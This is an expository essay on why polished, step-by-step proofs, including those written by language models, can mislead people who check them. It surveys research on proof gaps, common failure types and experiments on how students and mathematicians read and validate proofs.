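# Why fluent step-by-step derivations mislead people who check AI-generated proofs

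## How can a proof be wrong when every line looks right?

A mathematical proof derives a statement, called a theorem, from statements that mathematicians already accept. Anyone with the right training can in principle check that the theorem must hold, but people make mistakes when they check. Some proofs are now written by language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text that produce new text by predicting piece by piece what comes next. These models have written correct proofs of hard results, but they also write proofs that contain errors and read just as well.

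*Validation* is reading a purported proof to decide whether it is correct. It differs from reading to understand. A student usually assumes a textbook proof is correct and looks for the idea, while a journal referee may grasp the idea quickly and then spend weeks checking whether it works. Rejecting a correct proof wastes the author's time, but a *false acceptance*, which is judging an incorrect proof to be correct, tends to do more harm because other people build on the result.

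The same difficulty arises outside mathematics. A model often gives its answer with a *reasoning chain*, a step-by-step explanation. An *alignment argument* is an argument that an AI system, or a method of training one, will or will not lead to the behaviour its developers intend. Both can look like derivations without resting on agreed axioms. Proofs are a clearer case, because mathematicians can usually settle which ones are wrong. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, give the example of Edward Nelson, who claimed in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, contradict one another. This went strongly against what other mathematicians believed, but once someone pointed out a subtle flaw in the argument, Nelson accepted it and withdrew the claim.

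### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Nearly all published proofs are *prose proofs*, written for human readers in a mixture of sentences and symbols. A *formal proof* uses a language so precise that a computer can check every step. The idea goes back about a century to David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition, in which a proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or the result of a single rule, which allows "B" to come next if "A" and "A implies B" are already on the list. Checking such a list requires no judgement, so programs called *proof assistants*, such as Lean, can do it.

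To Nesterov's knowledge, no mathematician has ever submitted an article with proofs in Hilbert's form, and their size explains why. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) turned several proofs into networks in which each node is a claim and the links show which claims support it. The original text of Euclid's geometry gave 475 nodes, while a version built with the proof assistant Coq gave 174,597, too many for a person to read in any useful sense.

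*Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2019) describes a view common among mathematicians since the turn of the twentieth century, that a prose proof is correct if there is a corresponding formal derivation of its theorem. Avigad points out that formal derivations are complex and fragile and look quite different from prose proofs, so it is hard to see how someone who reads only the prose can judge whether the derivation exists.

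### Warrants and gaps

The line "*n*² is even, so *n* is even" holds because the square of an odd number is always odd. A reason like this, which justifies the step from earlier lines to the next, is a *warrant*. Writers often leave warrants unstated, and a place where the reader must supply one is a *gap*.

Most gaps in proofs are deliberate, although in everyday speech "gap" suggests a defect. In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that authors often leave gaps on purpose, and that refereeing limits the number of certain kinds of gap. If an author justified every step, the idea of the proof would be hard to find among details that the intended readers already know.

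It is hard to say when a gap in a proof is acceptable. Hamami concludes in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* that the standard has to come from what members of a mathematical community count as a justification, so whether a step is complete depends partly on who is reading. Hamami also shows why definitions based on formal derivations fail. If a gap is any step for which the author has not written out a formal derivation, then almost every proof in the literature is full of gaps, including those that mathematicians regard as complete. If a gap is instead a step for which no formal derivation can exist, then an author could write down the axioms, write "hence the prime number theorem", and leave no gap, since a formal proof of that theorem exists. A compromise is to allow any step that a competent person could *routinely* turn into a formal derivation,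 but nobody has managed to say what "routinely" means, and people who do this work report that it is almost never routine.

Hamami also adopts the philosopher Don Fallis's classification, which sorts gaps by what the author did. In an *enthymematic* gap, the author has a full sequence of steps in mind but does not write all of it down. In an *untraversed* gap, the author has never tried to verify directly that each step follows. In an *inferential* gap, the sequence the author has in mind is not a proof. Only the inferential gap is an error, but all three can appear in print as the same words, "it follows that". A referee can ask a human author which kind of gap it was, but if the referee asks a language model, the reply also has to be checked.

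Readers of a prose proof therefore supply some of the reasoning between its lines themselves. If a reader thinks of a plausible justification for a step that has no valid one, the gap is still in the proof. How readers divide their attention between the written lines and the unstated reasoning that connects them is a question for experiments on proof reading.

### A worked example

A proof has *local validity* when each step, taken on its own, follows from the lines it cites. It has *global soundness* when the steps together establish the stated theorem under its stated hypotheses. In a formal proof, local validity guarantees global soundness, provided that the last line is the intended theorem and no extra assumption has been added. A prose proof can be locally valid without being globally sound, because a line of prose rarely states all the conditions it depends on. A false theorem from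 first-year analysis illustrates this.

A function is *continuous* at a point *x* if small changes in the input produce small changes in the output. More exactly, for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that the function's value at any point within δ of *x* differs from its value at *x* by less than ε. A sequence of functions *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃, … converges *pointwise* to a function *f* if, at each point *x*, *f*ₙ(*x*) approaches *f*(*x*) as *n* grows.

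Claim: if every *f*ₙ is continuous on the interval [0, 1] and the sequence converges pointwise to *f*, then *f* is continuous.

1. Fix a point *x* in [0, 1] and a tolerance ε > 0.
2. Since *f*ₙ(*x*) converges to *f*(*x*), we have |*f*ₙ(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < ε/3 for all sufficiently large *n*.
3. Likewise, at a nearby point *y*, we have |*f*ₙ(*y*) − *f*(*y*)| < ε/3 for all sufficiently large *n*.
4. Choose an *n* large enough for lines 2 and 3. Since *f*ₙ is continuous at *x*, there is a δ > 0 such that |*f*ₙ(*x*) − *f*ₙ(*y*)| < ε/3 whenever |*x* − *y*| < δ.
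5. By the triangle inequality, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ |*f*(*x*) − *f*ₙ(*x*)| + |*f*ₙ(*x*) − *f*ₙ(*y*)| + |*f*ₙ(*y*) − *f*(*y*)| < ε whenever |*x* − *y*| < δ.
6. So *f* is continuous at *x*. Since *x* was arbitrary, *f* is continuous on [0, 1].

Anyone who has taken a course in analysis has seen each of these moves many times, but the claim is false. Let *f*ₙ(*x*) = *x*ⁿ. Each function is continuous. As *n* grows, *x*ⁿ shrinks to 0 for any *x* below 1 and stays equal to 1 at *x* = 1, so the limit *f* is 0 everywhere except at the right-hand end, where it jumps to 1.

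The fault shows up at *x* = 1 with ε = 0.3, so that each third is 0.1. Line 3 then requires *y*ⁿ < 0.1, which takes an *n* of at least 230 at *y* = 0.99, 2,302 at *y* = 0.999, and 23,025 at *y* = 0.9999. The closer *y* is to 1, the larger *n* must be, so the "sufficiently large" *n* in line 3 depends on *y*, and no single *n* works for all nearby points.

The argument still fails if *n* varies with *y*, because continuity requires δ to be chosen before *y*, and here δ depends on *n*, which depends on *y*. For *y* = 0.99, the smallest *n* that satisfies line 3 is 230. The function *x*²³⁰ is within 0.1 of 1 only when *x* is within about 0.00046 of 1, and 0.99 is 0.01 away, so line 4 does not apply to it. The same conflict arises for any *y*, because line 3 requires *y*ⁿ to be below 0.1 and line 4 requires it to be above 0.9.

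Each line looks right on its own because the notation hides the threshold's dependence on *y*. If the threshold in line 3 had been written *N*(*y*), most readers would have stopped at line 5, where the word "whenever" lets *y* range over a whole neighbourhood although *n* suits only one *y*. The slip is harder to see because a true theorem has almost the same proof. In that theorem the functions converge *uniformly*, meaning that one *n* works for every point, and a reader who remembers its proof will find all its estimates here in their usual places. Beginners are not the only ones who make this error. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a theorem of this kind about infinite series in 1821, and Niels Henrik Abel pointed out exceptions to it in 1826, though historians still disagree about whether Cauchy had a stronger notion of convergence in mind.

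### Ways to fail

The limit "proof" fails because it needs uniform convergence, which the claim does not assume. Other proofs fail in different ways while their steps still look sound, and the table gives one example of each.

| What goes wrong | Instance |
|---|---|
| Proving the converse | Asked to show that every whole number with an odd number of divisors is a perfect square, a writer shows that every perfect square has an odd number of divisors. |
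| Dropping a hypothesis | A writer takes the maximum of a continuous function on an interval and forgets that the interval must include its endpoints; 1/*x* has no maximum on 0 < *x* ≤ 1. |
| Omitting a case | A writer proves *x*² ≥ *x* for *x* ≥ 1 and for *x* ≤ 0 and declares it true of all numbers; it fails at *x* = ½. |
| Citing a theorem with a different content | For the claim that evenly spaced runs of primes can be as long as one likes, a writer cites Dirichlet's theorem, which is about the number of primes in a single endless progression. |
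| Assuming the conclusion | To prove that sin *x*/*x* tends to 1 as *x* tends to 0, a writer uses the derivative of sin *x* at 0, which is that same limit. |
| Proving a different statement | Asked to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4, a writer gives the well-known short argument for remainder 3. |

The statements about divisors, runs of primes, sin *x*/*x* and remainders are true, even though their proofs are invalid. A checker who tests these statements on examples will find nothing wrong and may become more confident in the proofs. Only the statements about the maximum and the inequality have counterexamples.

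Careful line-by-line reading also misses these errors if the reader checks only whether each line follows from the ones before. Every line of the argument about perfect squares can be correct, and the reader finds the error only by comparing the last line with the theorem and noticing that the implication is reversed. The proof with the omitted case has no bad line to find because the error is a missing line. To check the use of Dirichlet's theorem, the reader has to know or look up what Dirichlet proved.

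Even a formal proof can establish the wrong statement. Klowden and Tao describe how this could happen with Fermat's last theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when *n* is greater than 2. The usual wording assumes that natural numbers start at 1. If a formal version lets them start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and a computer will correctly certify a proof that the mistranslated theorem is false. Language models' prose proofs can also go wrong in ways that checking each line may miss. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) lists among the recurring faults a false premise presented as background knowledge, a silently altered problem, and correct local steps with no argument that they fit together.

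### Why length matters

A longer proof has more steps where an error can occur. Suppose that each step of a 200-step proof is correct with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all the steps are correct is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, so almost one such proof in five will contain an error. If each step is correct with probability 0.99, the probability that the whole proof is correct drops to about 0.13. Viteri and DeDeo, who trace the argument back to David Hume, say that with an error rate of one step in a thousand, a proof longer than about seven hundred steps is more likely to contain an error than not.

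Taken literally, this calculation would make long proofs less trustworthy than ordinary beliefs, and mathematicians do not treat them that way. It leaves out the fact that a wrong step can often be repaired easily without changing the theorem. It also leaves out the way errors cluster. An author who has misunderstood a definition will probably misuse it each time it comes up, so a proof may have either no errors or many.

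Viteri and DeDeo concentrate on a different omission. Real proofs are not simple chains, because their authors return to earlier claims and sometimes support a claim in more than one way. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of error, a single chain of 200 steps contains an error with probability 0.18. If two separate chains of 100 steps each lead to the same conclusion, the probability that both contain an error is 0.095 × 0.095, or about 0.009. That is a twentieth of the single chain's risk, as long as the two chains are independent.

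They then model how a reader's confidence might spread through such a network. Belief flows forward, from premises to conclusions, and backward, since a conclusion that seems right supports the steps behind it. They ran the model on 48 proofs built with Coq and on four older or hand-coded texts. With an error rate of one in a hundred per step, the modeled degree of belief in the final theorem was above 0.9 every time, and in many cases above 0.999.

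No readers took part, so this is a theory about confidence and not a measurement of it. One of the four texts, Spinoza's *Ethics*, is a work of metaphysics laid out like Euclid, with axioms, propositions and explicit cross-references, and it scores 0.906. At the same error rate, a straight chain of its 572 claims would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being free of errors. The higher score comes from the way the claims support one another, and an author can arrange false claims in that way too. Viteri and DeDeo accept that their model covers false beliefs as well as true ones. They mention the long-standing gaps in proofs of Euler's formula for polyhedra, where steps that seemed intuitively true led people to neglect flaws in more basic claims. If the model is roughly right, a densely cross-referenced proof can make a reader nearly certain even when there is a considerable chance that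 it contains an error.

### Simil-proofs

Strictly speaking, there is no such thing as a false proof. The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli calls "proof" a success term, because a purported proof with a serious error was never a proof. Mathematicians reading a new paper therefore need another word for the argument in front of them. In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, De Toffoli (2021) introduces the term *simil-proof* for an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts and may or may not be one. The full definition requires that other suitably trained people be able to grasp the argument, and that it broadly meet the standards of the community to which its author addresses it. At least one person must also have checked all its parts, judged them correct and accepted the whole as a proof. A later working definition, in *Proofs for a Price* (De Toffoli, 2024),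 adds that the argument has not met with serious criticism.

Mathematicians reject proofs with blatant mistakes. Many of the proofs they accept are correct, but some are famous failures. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours suffice for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the gap. Max Dehn published a lemma about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces in 1910, and Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in its proof in 1929. By then, others had used the lemma to prove many further results, and nobody proved it correctly until 1957. Kempe's and Dehn's theorems were both true, but Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, discovered in 2013 that a result he had published more than ten years earlier was false.

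These are the well-known cases, and estimates of the total are based on little evidence. Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 catalogue in which Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, suggests that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain an incorrect proof or theorem. That figure draws on the reviews of one careful reader, George Bergman of Berkeley, and may not hold for the literature as a whole. It still suggests that expert readers miss many errors.

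Readers have managed fairly well until now partly because a proof's appearance used to be informative. Klowden and Tao write of the "smell" of an argument, the impression that experienced mathematicians form before they check any individual step. This impression is useful when the author is human, because people with good mathematical intuition tend to write arguments that are mostly right and whose errors others can fix, while people without it tend to show it in their writing. But training pushes a language model's output to resemble correct proofs whether or not the mathematics is correct. Klowden and Tao report AI-written arguments that look flawless but rest on elementary mistakes, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. No human author who writes so well would make that mistake, so a reader who judges by style has little reason to look for it.

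An argument that rests on such a blunder is not a simil-proof, at least once somebody has read the line in question, but an argument with a subtler flaw may well be one. Human and AI-generated proofs may also differ in how much checking they have had before a referee starts. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, after years of work, the argument had already passed at least his own demanding check. It still had a serious gap, which came to light a few months later and took about a year to close. A language model's proof may not have had even that much human scrutiny, in which case the first person to check it is doing the author's checking as well as the referee's.

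## How do people read a proof they are asked to check?

People check proofs mostly in silence and do not always describe accurately what they did, so researchers in mathematics education have asked students and mathematicians to judge proofs while thinking aloud or while a camera tracked their eyes. The proofs in these studies were all written by people, and most had fewer than ten lines. The results are still relevant to a common suspicion about fluent proofs, that checkers follow the individual steps and neglect whether the steps together prove the theorem.

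### Students and four short arguments

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates at an American state university who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student judged four arguments, all written by earlier students, for the theorem that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then *n* is a multiple of 3.

Only one of the arguments proves that *n* is a multiple of 3 whenever *n*² is. It starts from the assumption that *n* is not a multiple of 3, so that *n* is either 3*k* + 1 or 3*k* + 2, and shows that the square leaves remainder 1 in both cases. The *error-filled argument* needlessly splits the problem into odd and even cases and writes an odd number as 3*n* + 1. The *gap argument* rewrites *n*² = 3*x* as *n* · *n* = 3*x* and concludes without justification that 3 divides *n*. The *converse argument* correctly starts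 from the assumption that *n*² is a multiple of 3, but its next line is "Then *n* = 3*m*", which is what it had to prove. The algebra that follows shows only that *n*² is a multiple of 3.

On first reading, the students gave 15 correct verdicts out of 32, 8 wrong ones and 9 answers of "unsure". Selden and Selden compare this with guessing, but the comparison is loose, because a coin flip has no "unsure" outcome and 15 of the students' 23 definite verdicts were correct. By the end of the interview, when they had to choose, 26 of the 32 verdicts were correct. The interviewer, who was also their course instructor, kept asking questions, such as where a particular letter had come from, that sent students back to lines they had already read. The students could often find an error when prompted to look again, but nobody knows how many they would have found on their own.

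The converse argument misled students the most. At first four students accepted it, two were unsure and two rejected it, and one student called it the easiest of the four arguments to understand. Most of the faults students noticed were in the notation. Five of them objected to equations such as *n*² = 9*n*², and most spent a long time on a garbled line of the error-filled argument that has no effect on what follows. Only two students recognised that the converse argument proved the converse and not the theorem. They were also the only two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview, though in so small a sample they may simply have been the strongest students.

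The students said they read proofs step by step, more than once, and made sure that everything was supported. Selden and Selden conclude that such descriptions are a poor guide to whether a student can check a proof. Several students seem to have relied on a feeling that the text made sense, and a clear argument for the wrong statement can produce that feeling as easily as a proof can.

### Mathematicians and the same arguments

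Counting correct verdicts can overstate how well people check proofs. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, cites an earlier experiment in which he and Lara Alcock gave 13 mathematics students a flawed proof in analysis. Six students rejected it, but only two of those six had a sound mathematical reason.

Selden and Selden had written that mathematicians agree about such arguments to a remarkable degree, but they had not tested any mathematicians. Weber gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians, none of them a number theorist, and asked them to think aloud. All eight rejected the error-filled argument and the converse argument. One rejected the correct proof because of its awkward opening lines. Two judged the gap argument valid, five judged it invalid and one would not decide.

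All eight had seen how to fill the gap. If a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors, and 3 is prime. Nobody doubted that the step was true, but they disagreed about whether a student on an introductory course could use that theorem without saying so, since it makes the exercise trivial. This fits Hamami's view that whether a step is complete depends partly on its audience.

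Weber also used up to four harder arguments, some of them about twenty lines long. Across both sets, the mathematicians met 225 assertions that they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 of these without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. For the other 77 they gave some reason for accepting the step:

| How the mathematicians satisfied themselves | Assertions |
|---|---|
| A proof of the step | 15 |
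| An informal argument from the properties of the objects | 33 |
| Examples | 19 |
| Other | 10 |

One mathematician, checking whether 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever *a* is even, tried *a* = 2, got 10, and moved on. The same mathematician wondered whether every whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number, tried a few small cases, and found the claim reasonable. Both claims are true, and the participants said they knew the subject well enough to tell when they could rely on examples. In some of these cases, though, the reader accepted a line because it was probably right, without finding out why it followed. A reader who checks this way could also accept a false claim that holds for small numbers.

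Silent acceptance is harder to interpret. Many of the 122 assertions were elementary, and an expert may verify such a line while reading it. Researchers listening to someone think aloud can't tell whether a silent reader verified a line this way or didn't check it at all.

### What eye movements add

Asking people to talk while they read may also change how they read. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock instead recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University in England. Each participant judged six arguments on a screen, alone and with no time limit.

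Four of these were the arguments about multiples of 3. The fifth, here called the *logarithm argument*, derives the integral of 1/*x* from the rule for integrating other powers of *x*, by letting the power approach −1. The sixth, the *primes argument*, is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4. It relies on the false statement that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1. For example, 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor is 3. Weber's mathematicians had seen a version of this argument too. The table shows how many people in each group accepted each argument.

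| Argument | Fault | Weber's 8 mathematicians | 12 mathematicians, 2012 | 18 students, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-filled | Many | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Correct proof | None, though awkward | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Gap | Key step unjustified | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Converse | Assumes the conclusion | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Logarithm | Disputed | not shown | 6 | 11 |
| Primes | One false line | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The 12 mathematicians gave 36 verdicts on the three arguments with clear mistakes, and all were correct. The students accepted those arguments in 28 of 54 cases, and they accepted the converse argument exactly as often as the correct proof.

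Students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in total reading time, but students spent 55 per cent of it looking at formulae, compared with 45 per cent for mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulae over the whole session, and the mathematicians spent longer on the words. Most of the logic in a short proof is in the words, in phrases such as "suppose", "for all" and "therefore". Each time students' eyes landed on a formula, they rested there for 433 milliseconds on average, compared with 343 for mathematicians, so the symbols may have taken students more effort.

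Mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, and students about 53 times. The extra movements were mainly between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for warrants and tested this on the primes argument. They sorted its pairs of consecutive lines by whether the second line needed a warrant, and counted how often a reader looked back from the second line to the first and then returned. On average, each mathematician did this 14.9 more times for pairs that needed a warrant than for pairs that did not, and each student did it 5.0 more times.

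This is weaker support than it looks, because six of the eight transitions needed a warrant, so a reader who looked back more often everywhere would also show a larger difference. The explanation is still plausible because it agrees with what Weber heard mathematicians do aloud. It would also account for the verdicts, since readers can easily miss the false line in the primes argument unless they stop to ask why it should be true.

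### Do experts look at the whole first?

Inglis and Alcock took the terms *zooming in* and *zooming out* from *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011), which is based on interviews with nine research mathematicians about reading published work. Zooming in means reading line by line and filling the gap between each line and the next, mainly to check local validity. Zooming out means dividing the proof into a few large moves and asking whether together they prove the theorem, which is mainly a check of global soundness.

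Several of Weber's mathematicians said that they first read through a proof for its general flow and then return to the details. Seven of the eight did identify the type of proof and check which assumptions it made before going through the lines. This only partly supports their account, because a reader can often recognise a proof by contradiction from its first sentence alone.

The 2012 recordings suggest that readers did not usually skim the whole proof first. On average, students first looked at the last line after 66 per cent of their reading time, and mathematicians after 50 per cent. The results were almost the same for the correct proof on its own, although it combines a contradiction with two cases and so has more structure to survey than the others. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements did not match her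 account.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos reanalysed the recordings in 2013 and came to the opposite conclusion. They argued that averages conceal variation between readers, and that half of the mathematicians had finished a first read-through of the logarithm argument within 30 per cent of their reading time. They counted a first read-through as finished when the reader first looked at the last line. In their reply, *Skimming*, Inglis and Alcock showed that this measure is unreliable. One reader's gaze touched the last line after 0.6 per cent of the time and did not return to it until 51 per cent, so the early glance was probably a blink or a head movement. When they plotted every reader's complete path through the logarithm argument, the quickest first read-through took about 30 per cent of the time, which is too slow to call skimming.

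Weber and Mejia-Ramos also objected that the test proofs were too short, which was harder to answer. A reader has little need for an overview of a five-line proof. Inglis and Alcock accepted that skimming might appear only with more complicated proofs. Mathematicians do believe that they skim. In a survey by Mejia-Ramos and Weber, 92 per cent agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it line by line.

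In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) recorded ten mathematicians, each reading a research paper they had chosen and already planned to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages. Readers counted as skimming if they reached the last third of the paper within the first third of their reading time, after stray glances were smoothed out. None of the ten skimmed in this sense. If half of all mathematicians did, the chance of finding none in a sample of ten would be about one in a thousand. Inglis and Alcock also found no skimming within the first self-contained argument of each paper.

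The participants were reading as if to write a short summary for a review database, not to decide whether the paper was correct. This may matter less than it seems, because an eye-tracking study of experts and novices found negligible differences between reading a proof to understand it and reading one to check it (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018, *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*). Another weakness is that readers could turn the pages only in order, with the cursor keys, which makes it tedious to look ahead in a long paper.

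Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that the definition of a skim is also open to doubt. No session lasted longer than 65 minutes, so the reader of the 53-page paper spent at most 74 seconds per page on average, which is too fast for anyone to check research mathematics. The whole session may have been what mathematicians mean by a skim, with the line-by-line reading to follow on another day or not at all. The recordings are therefore evidence against a quick first pass within a single sitting, but they do not show whether experts survey a long proof over hours or weeks. They are also a reason for caution when a checker reports having examined both the structure and every step, because students and at least one mathematician sincerely described their reading in ways that did not match what they had done.

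### Different standards of validity

The logarithm argument, which divided the 12 mathematicians equally, has real gaps. In it, *y* stands for an expression that depends on the power of *x*, but *y* is treated as fixed while the power varies. The false theorem about continuous functions involved the same kind of hidden dependence. The argument also uses, without proof, the claim that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. A competent analyst can justify both steps, and the result is correct. The objections that Inglis and Alcock quote are instead about which definitions of the exponential and the logarithm the author had in mind and how much calculus was implicit in a phrase about the properties of *e*. One mathematician who raised such doubts still thought the argument was probably valid.

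Two experts may disagree about an argument like this because one missed a problem that the other saw, or because both saw it and differ over whether it matters. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The participants disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

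If the readers who accepted the argument had merely overlooked the problem, many of them should have changed their minds. People dislike retracting a judgement, so this is not certain, but a difference in standards explains the result better than carelessness does. Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it, which suggests that some readers accepted it as good enough rather than as certainly correct.

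In a later study, however, Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who agreed strongly that the typical proofs were valid but split over one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. But in the two earlier studies, six of the 20 mathematicians who judged the correct proof about multiples of 3 called it invalid, at least two of them because of how it was written. If one expert calls a proof "invalid" without explanation, the problem can therefore be anything from a false theorem to a badly ordered paragraph, and "valid" can mean that the reader was willing to fill in what the author left out.

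### Steps and the whole

Novices neglect the proof as a whole, as their acceptance of the converse argument shows, but they do not fully follow the steps either. They look at the symbols within the lines and put less effort into the reasons that connect one line to the next. For example, 8 of the 18 students accepted the primes argument, whose fault is a single false statement that a reader can refute with the number 9.

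Nothing in these experiments supports the suspicion for mathematicians. All 20 rejected the converse argument, and most of Weber's participants checked an argument's assumptions before its details. The mathematicians' eyes moved mainly between neighbouring lines, but a reader of a four-line proof can keep the theorem in mind without looking back at it.

However, the experiments were not a hard test of this ability. In each of the three arguments that all the mathematicians rejected, at least one line is false or does not follow from what came before. The converse argument goes wrong at its second line, where nothing justifies *n* = 3*m*, so a careful reader can reject it without thinking about the structure. A harder test would use an argument like the earlier one about perfect squares and their divisors, in which every line is correct but the last line is not the theorem. None of these studies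 gave mathematicians such an argument.

Length also changes the task. In 2012 the mathematicians looked at some forty lines of elementary mathematics for about 13 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds a line. At that rate, the 74 seconds per page available to the reader of the longest paper in 2018 would cover about four lines. In a long proof, the reader has to choose which warrants to look for, and the theorem, the definitions and the step that depends on them may be many pages apart. Experts' habit of comparing neighbouring lines does little to help them notice that a hypothesis stated on page 3 is missing by page 30.

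The faults in the test proofs are also more like a student's than a language model's. A garbled line or a misplaced assumption is a warning to check the rest carefully, and the participants knew that students had written the first four arguments. Half of Weber's mathematicians said they were more willing to assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it than if a colleague had. A model can make a student's mistake in prose that reads like a colleague's, so we can't use a perfect score on three short, clumsy arguments to estimate how often experts miss errors in long, polished ones.

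## Does formal appearance make an argument more convincing?

A *surface cue* is a feature of a text, such as its notation, tone or layout, that readers use as a sign of correctness. Readers can use an author's name in the same way. Researchers can measure how much a proof's style or its author's reputation sways readers by changing only how the argument looks or whose name is on it.

### The expected format

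Martin and Harel (1989), in *Proof frames of preservice elementary teachers*, gave 101 trainee primary-school teachers several arguments for the same statement and asked which counted as proofs. Some arguments only worked through examples. Others were written as general deductions, including false deductions in the format the trainees had learned to expect. More than half of the trainees accepted a set of examples or a false deduction as a valid proof, and nearly half gave high ratings to both examples and a deduction for the same claim.

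Harel and Larry Sowder later described a *ritual proof scheme*, in which the form of an argument convinces a student. One example is the belief that a geometry proof must be in two columns. Format can't explain all the trainees' mistakes, because many trainees also accepted lists of examples, which look nothing like a textbook proof. A trainee who accepted a false deduction may have trusted its format or missed the error.

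Healy and Hoyles (2000), in *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, asked high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds which arguments they would use themselves and which would get the best mark. Pupils often chose algebraic arguments for the best mark, even when the algebra was nonsense. In an invented example, a pupil tries to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by calling the numbers *x* and *y* and their sum *z*, writing *z* − *x* = *y* and *z* − *y* = *x*, and concluding that *z* is even. Both equations are true for any two numbers, so they don't show that *z* is even.

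For their own use, the pupils chose arguments they could evaluate and found convincing rather than algebra. The most successful pupils wrote their proofs in everyday language. The algebra therefore matched the pupils' idea of what would convince a teacher more than it convinced the pupils themselves. A referee who asks whether a paper meets a journal's standards may also be judging what other people expect.

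### A famous name

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) ran three online experiments with research mathematicians. Each participant read three arguments and rated how persuasive each one was on a scale from 0 to 100. For each argument, participants were randomly assigned to see or not see who had written it.

One argument, by the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, was openly heuristic: the digits of π look random, so a million sevens in a row should turn up somewhere. Another was a picture that J. E. Littlewood had offered as the whole proof of a theorem about repeatedly applying an increasing function. The third was a conventional prose proof. In two of the experiments it was a textbook proof of an upper limit for the size of the *n*th prime, and in the other it was a harder proof by George Pólya about the area under a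 curve. The table gives the mean ratings without and with the author's name.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (190 mathematicians) | Experiment 2 (71) | Experiment 3 (214) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers's heuristic argument | 36, 46 | 28, 40 | 24, 36 |
| Littlewood's picture | 36, 53 | 40, 64 | 36, 48 |
| Conventional proof | 82, 80 | 79, 79 | 90, 84 |

Names made the heuristic argument and the picture significantly more persuasive in every experiment, even the last, where participants were told to use only the information in the argument. Names made no significant difference to how persuasive the conventional proofs were.

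The first experiment also included 194 undergraduates, and Littlewood's name did not make the picture more persuasive to them. Of the 36 students who explained their rating of the picture, 13 said that a picture is not a proof, compared with 2 of 35 mathematicians. The mathematicians were more willing to consider the picture, so the name could influence them more.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that attaching a mathematician's name to an argument sways readers only if they still have doubts after reading it. One participant reasoned that a reputable mathematician would have mentioned any evidence to the contrary.

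The results for conventional proofs are less reassuring than they look, because the ratings were already high and left little room for a name to raise them. In the first experiment, Littlewood's name raised the rating by about 27 per cent of the gap between the anonymous rating and 100. If the textbook's name had closed the same share of the gap for the prime-number proof, the rating would have risen by only about 5 points. That is roughly the standard error of the comparison, so an experiment of that size would usually miss the effect. However, the named version did not score higher than the anonymous one in any of the three experiments.

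Both conventional proofs were also correct and short enough to follow, so the experiments cannot show whether a famous name makes an expert more likely to accept a flawed proof. If a name works by reducing a reader's remaining doubt, it should matter most for long, difficult proofs, where a reader can't check everything. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos made this prediction but did not test it.

### Words beside a picture

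In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics* (2009), the same two researchers tested whether prose makes a picture more convincing. They used Young's inequality, which applies to a rising curve that starts at the origin. The area under the curve from 0 to *a*, plus the area between the curve and the vertical axis up to height *b*, is at least the area of a rectangle with width *a* and height *b*.

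All the participants saw the same drawings illustrating a claim, and a random half also saw a paragraph describing the drawings. Of the 28 mathematicians who saw the paragraph, 19 said the evidence showed that the claim was definitely true, compared with 9 of the 28 who saw only the drawings. Among the undergraduates, 13 of the 34 who saw the paragraph said so, compared with 2 of the 24 who didn't.

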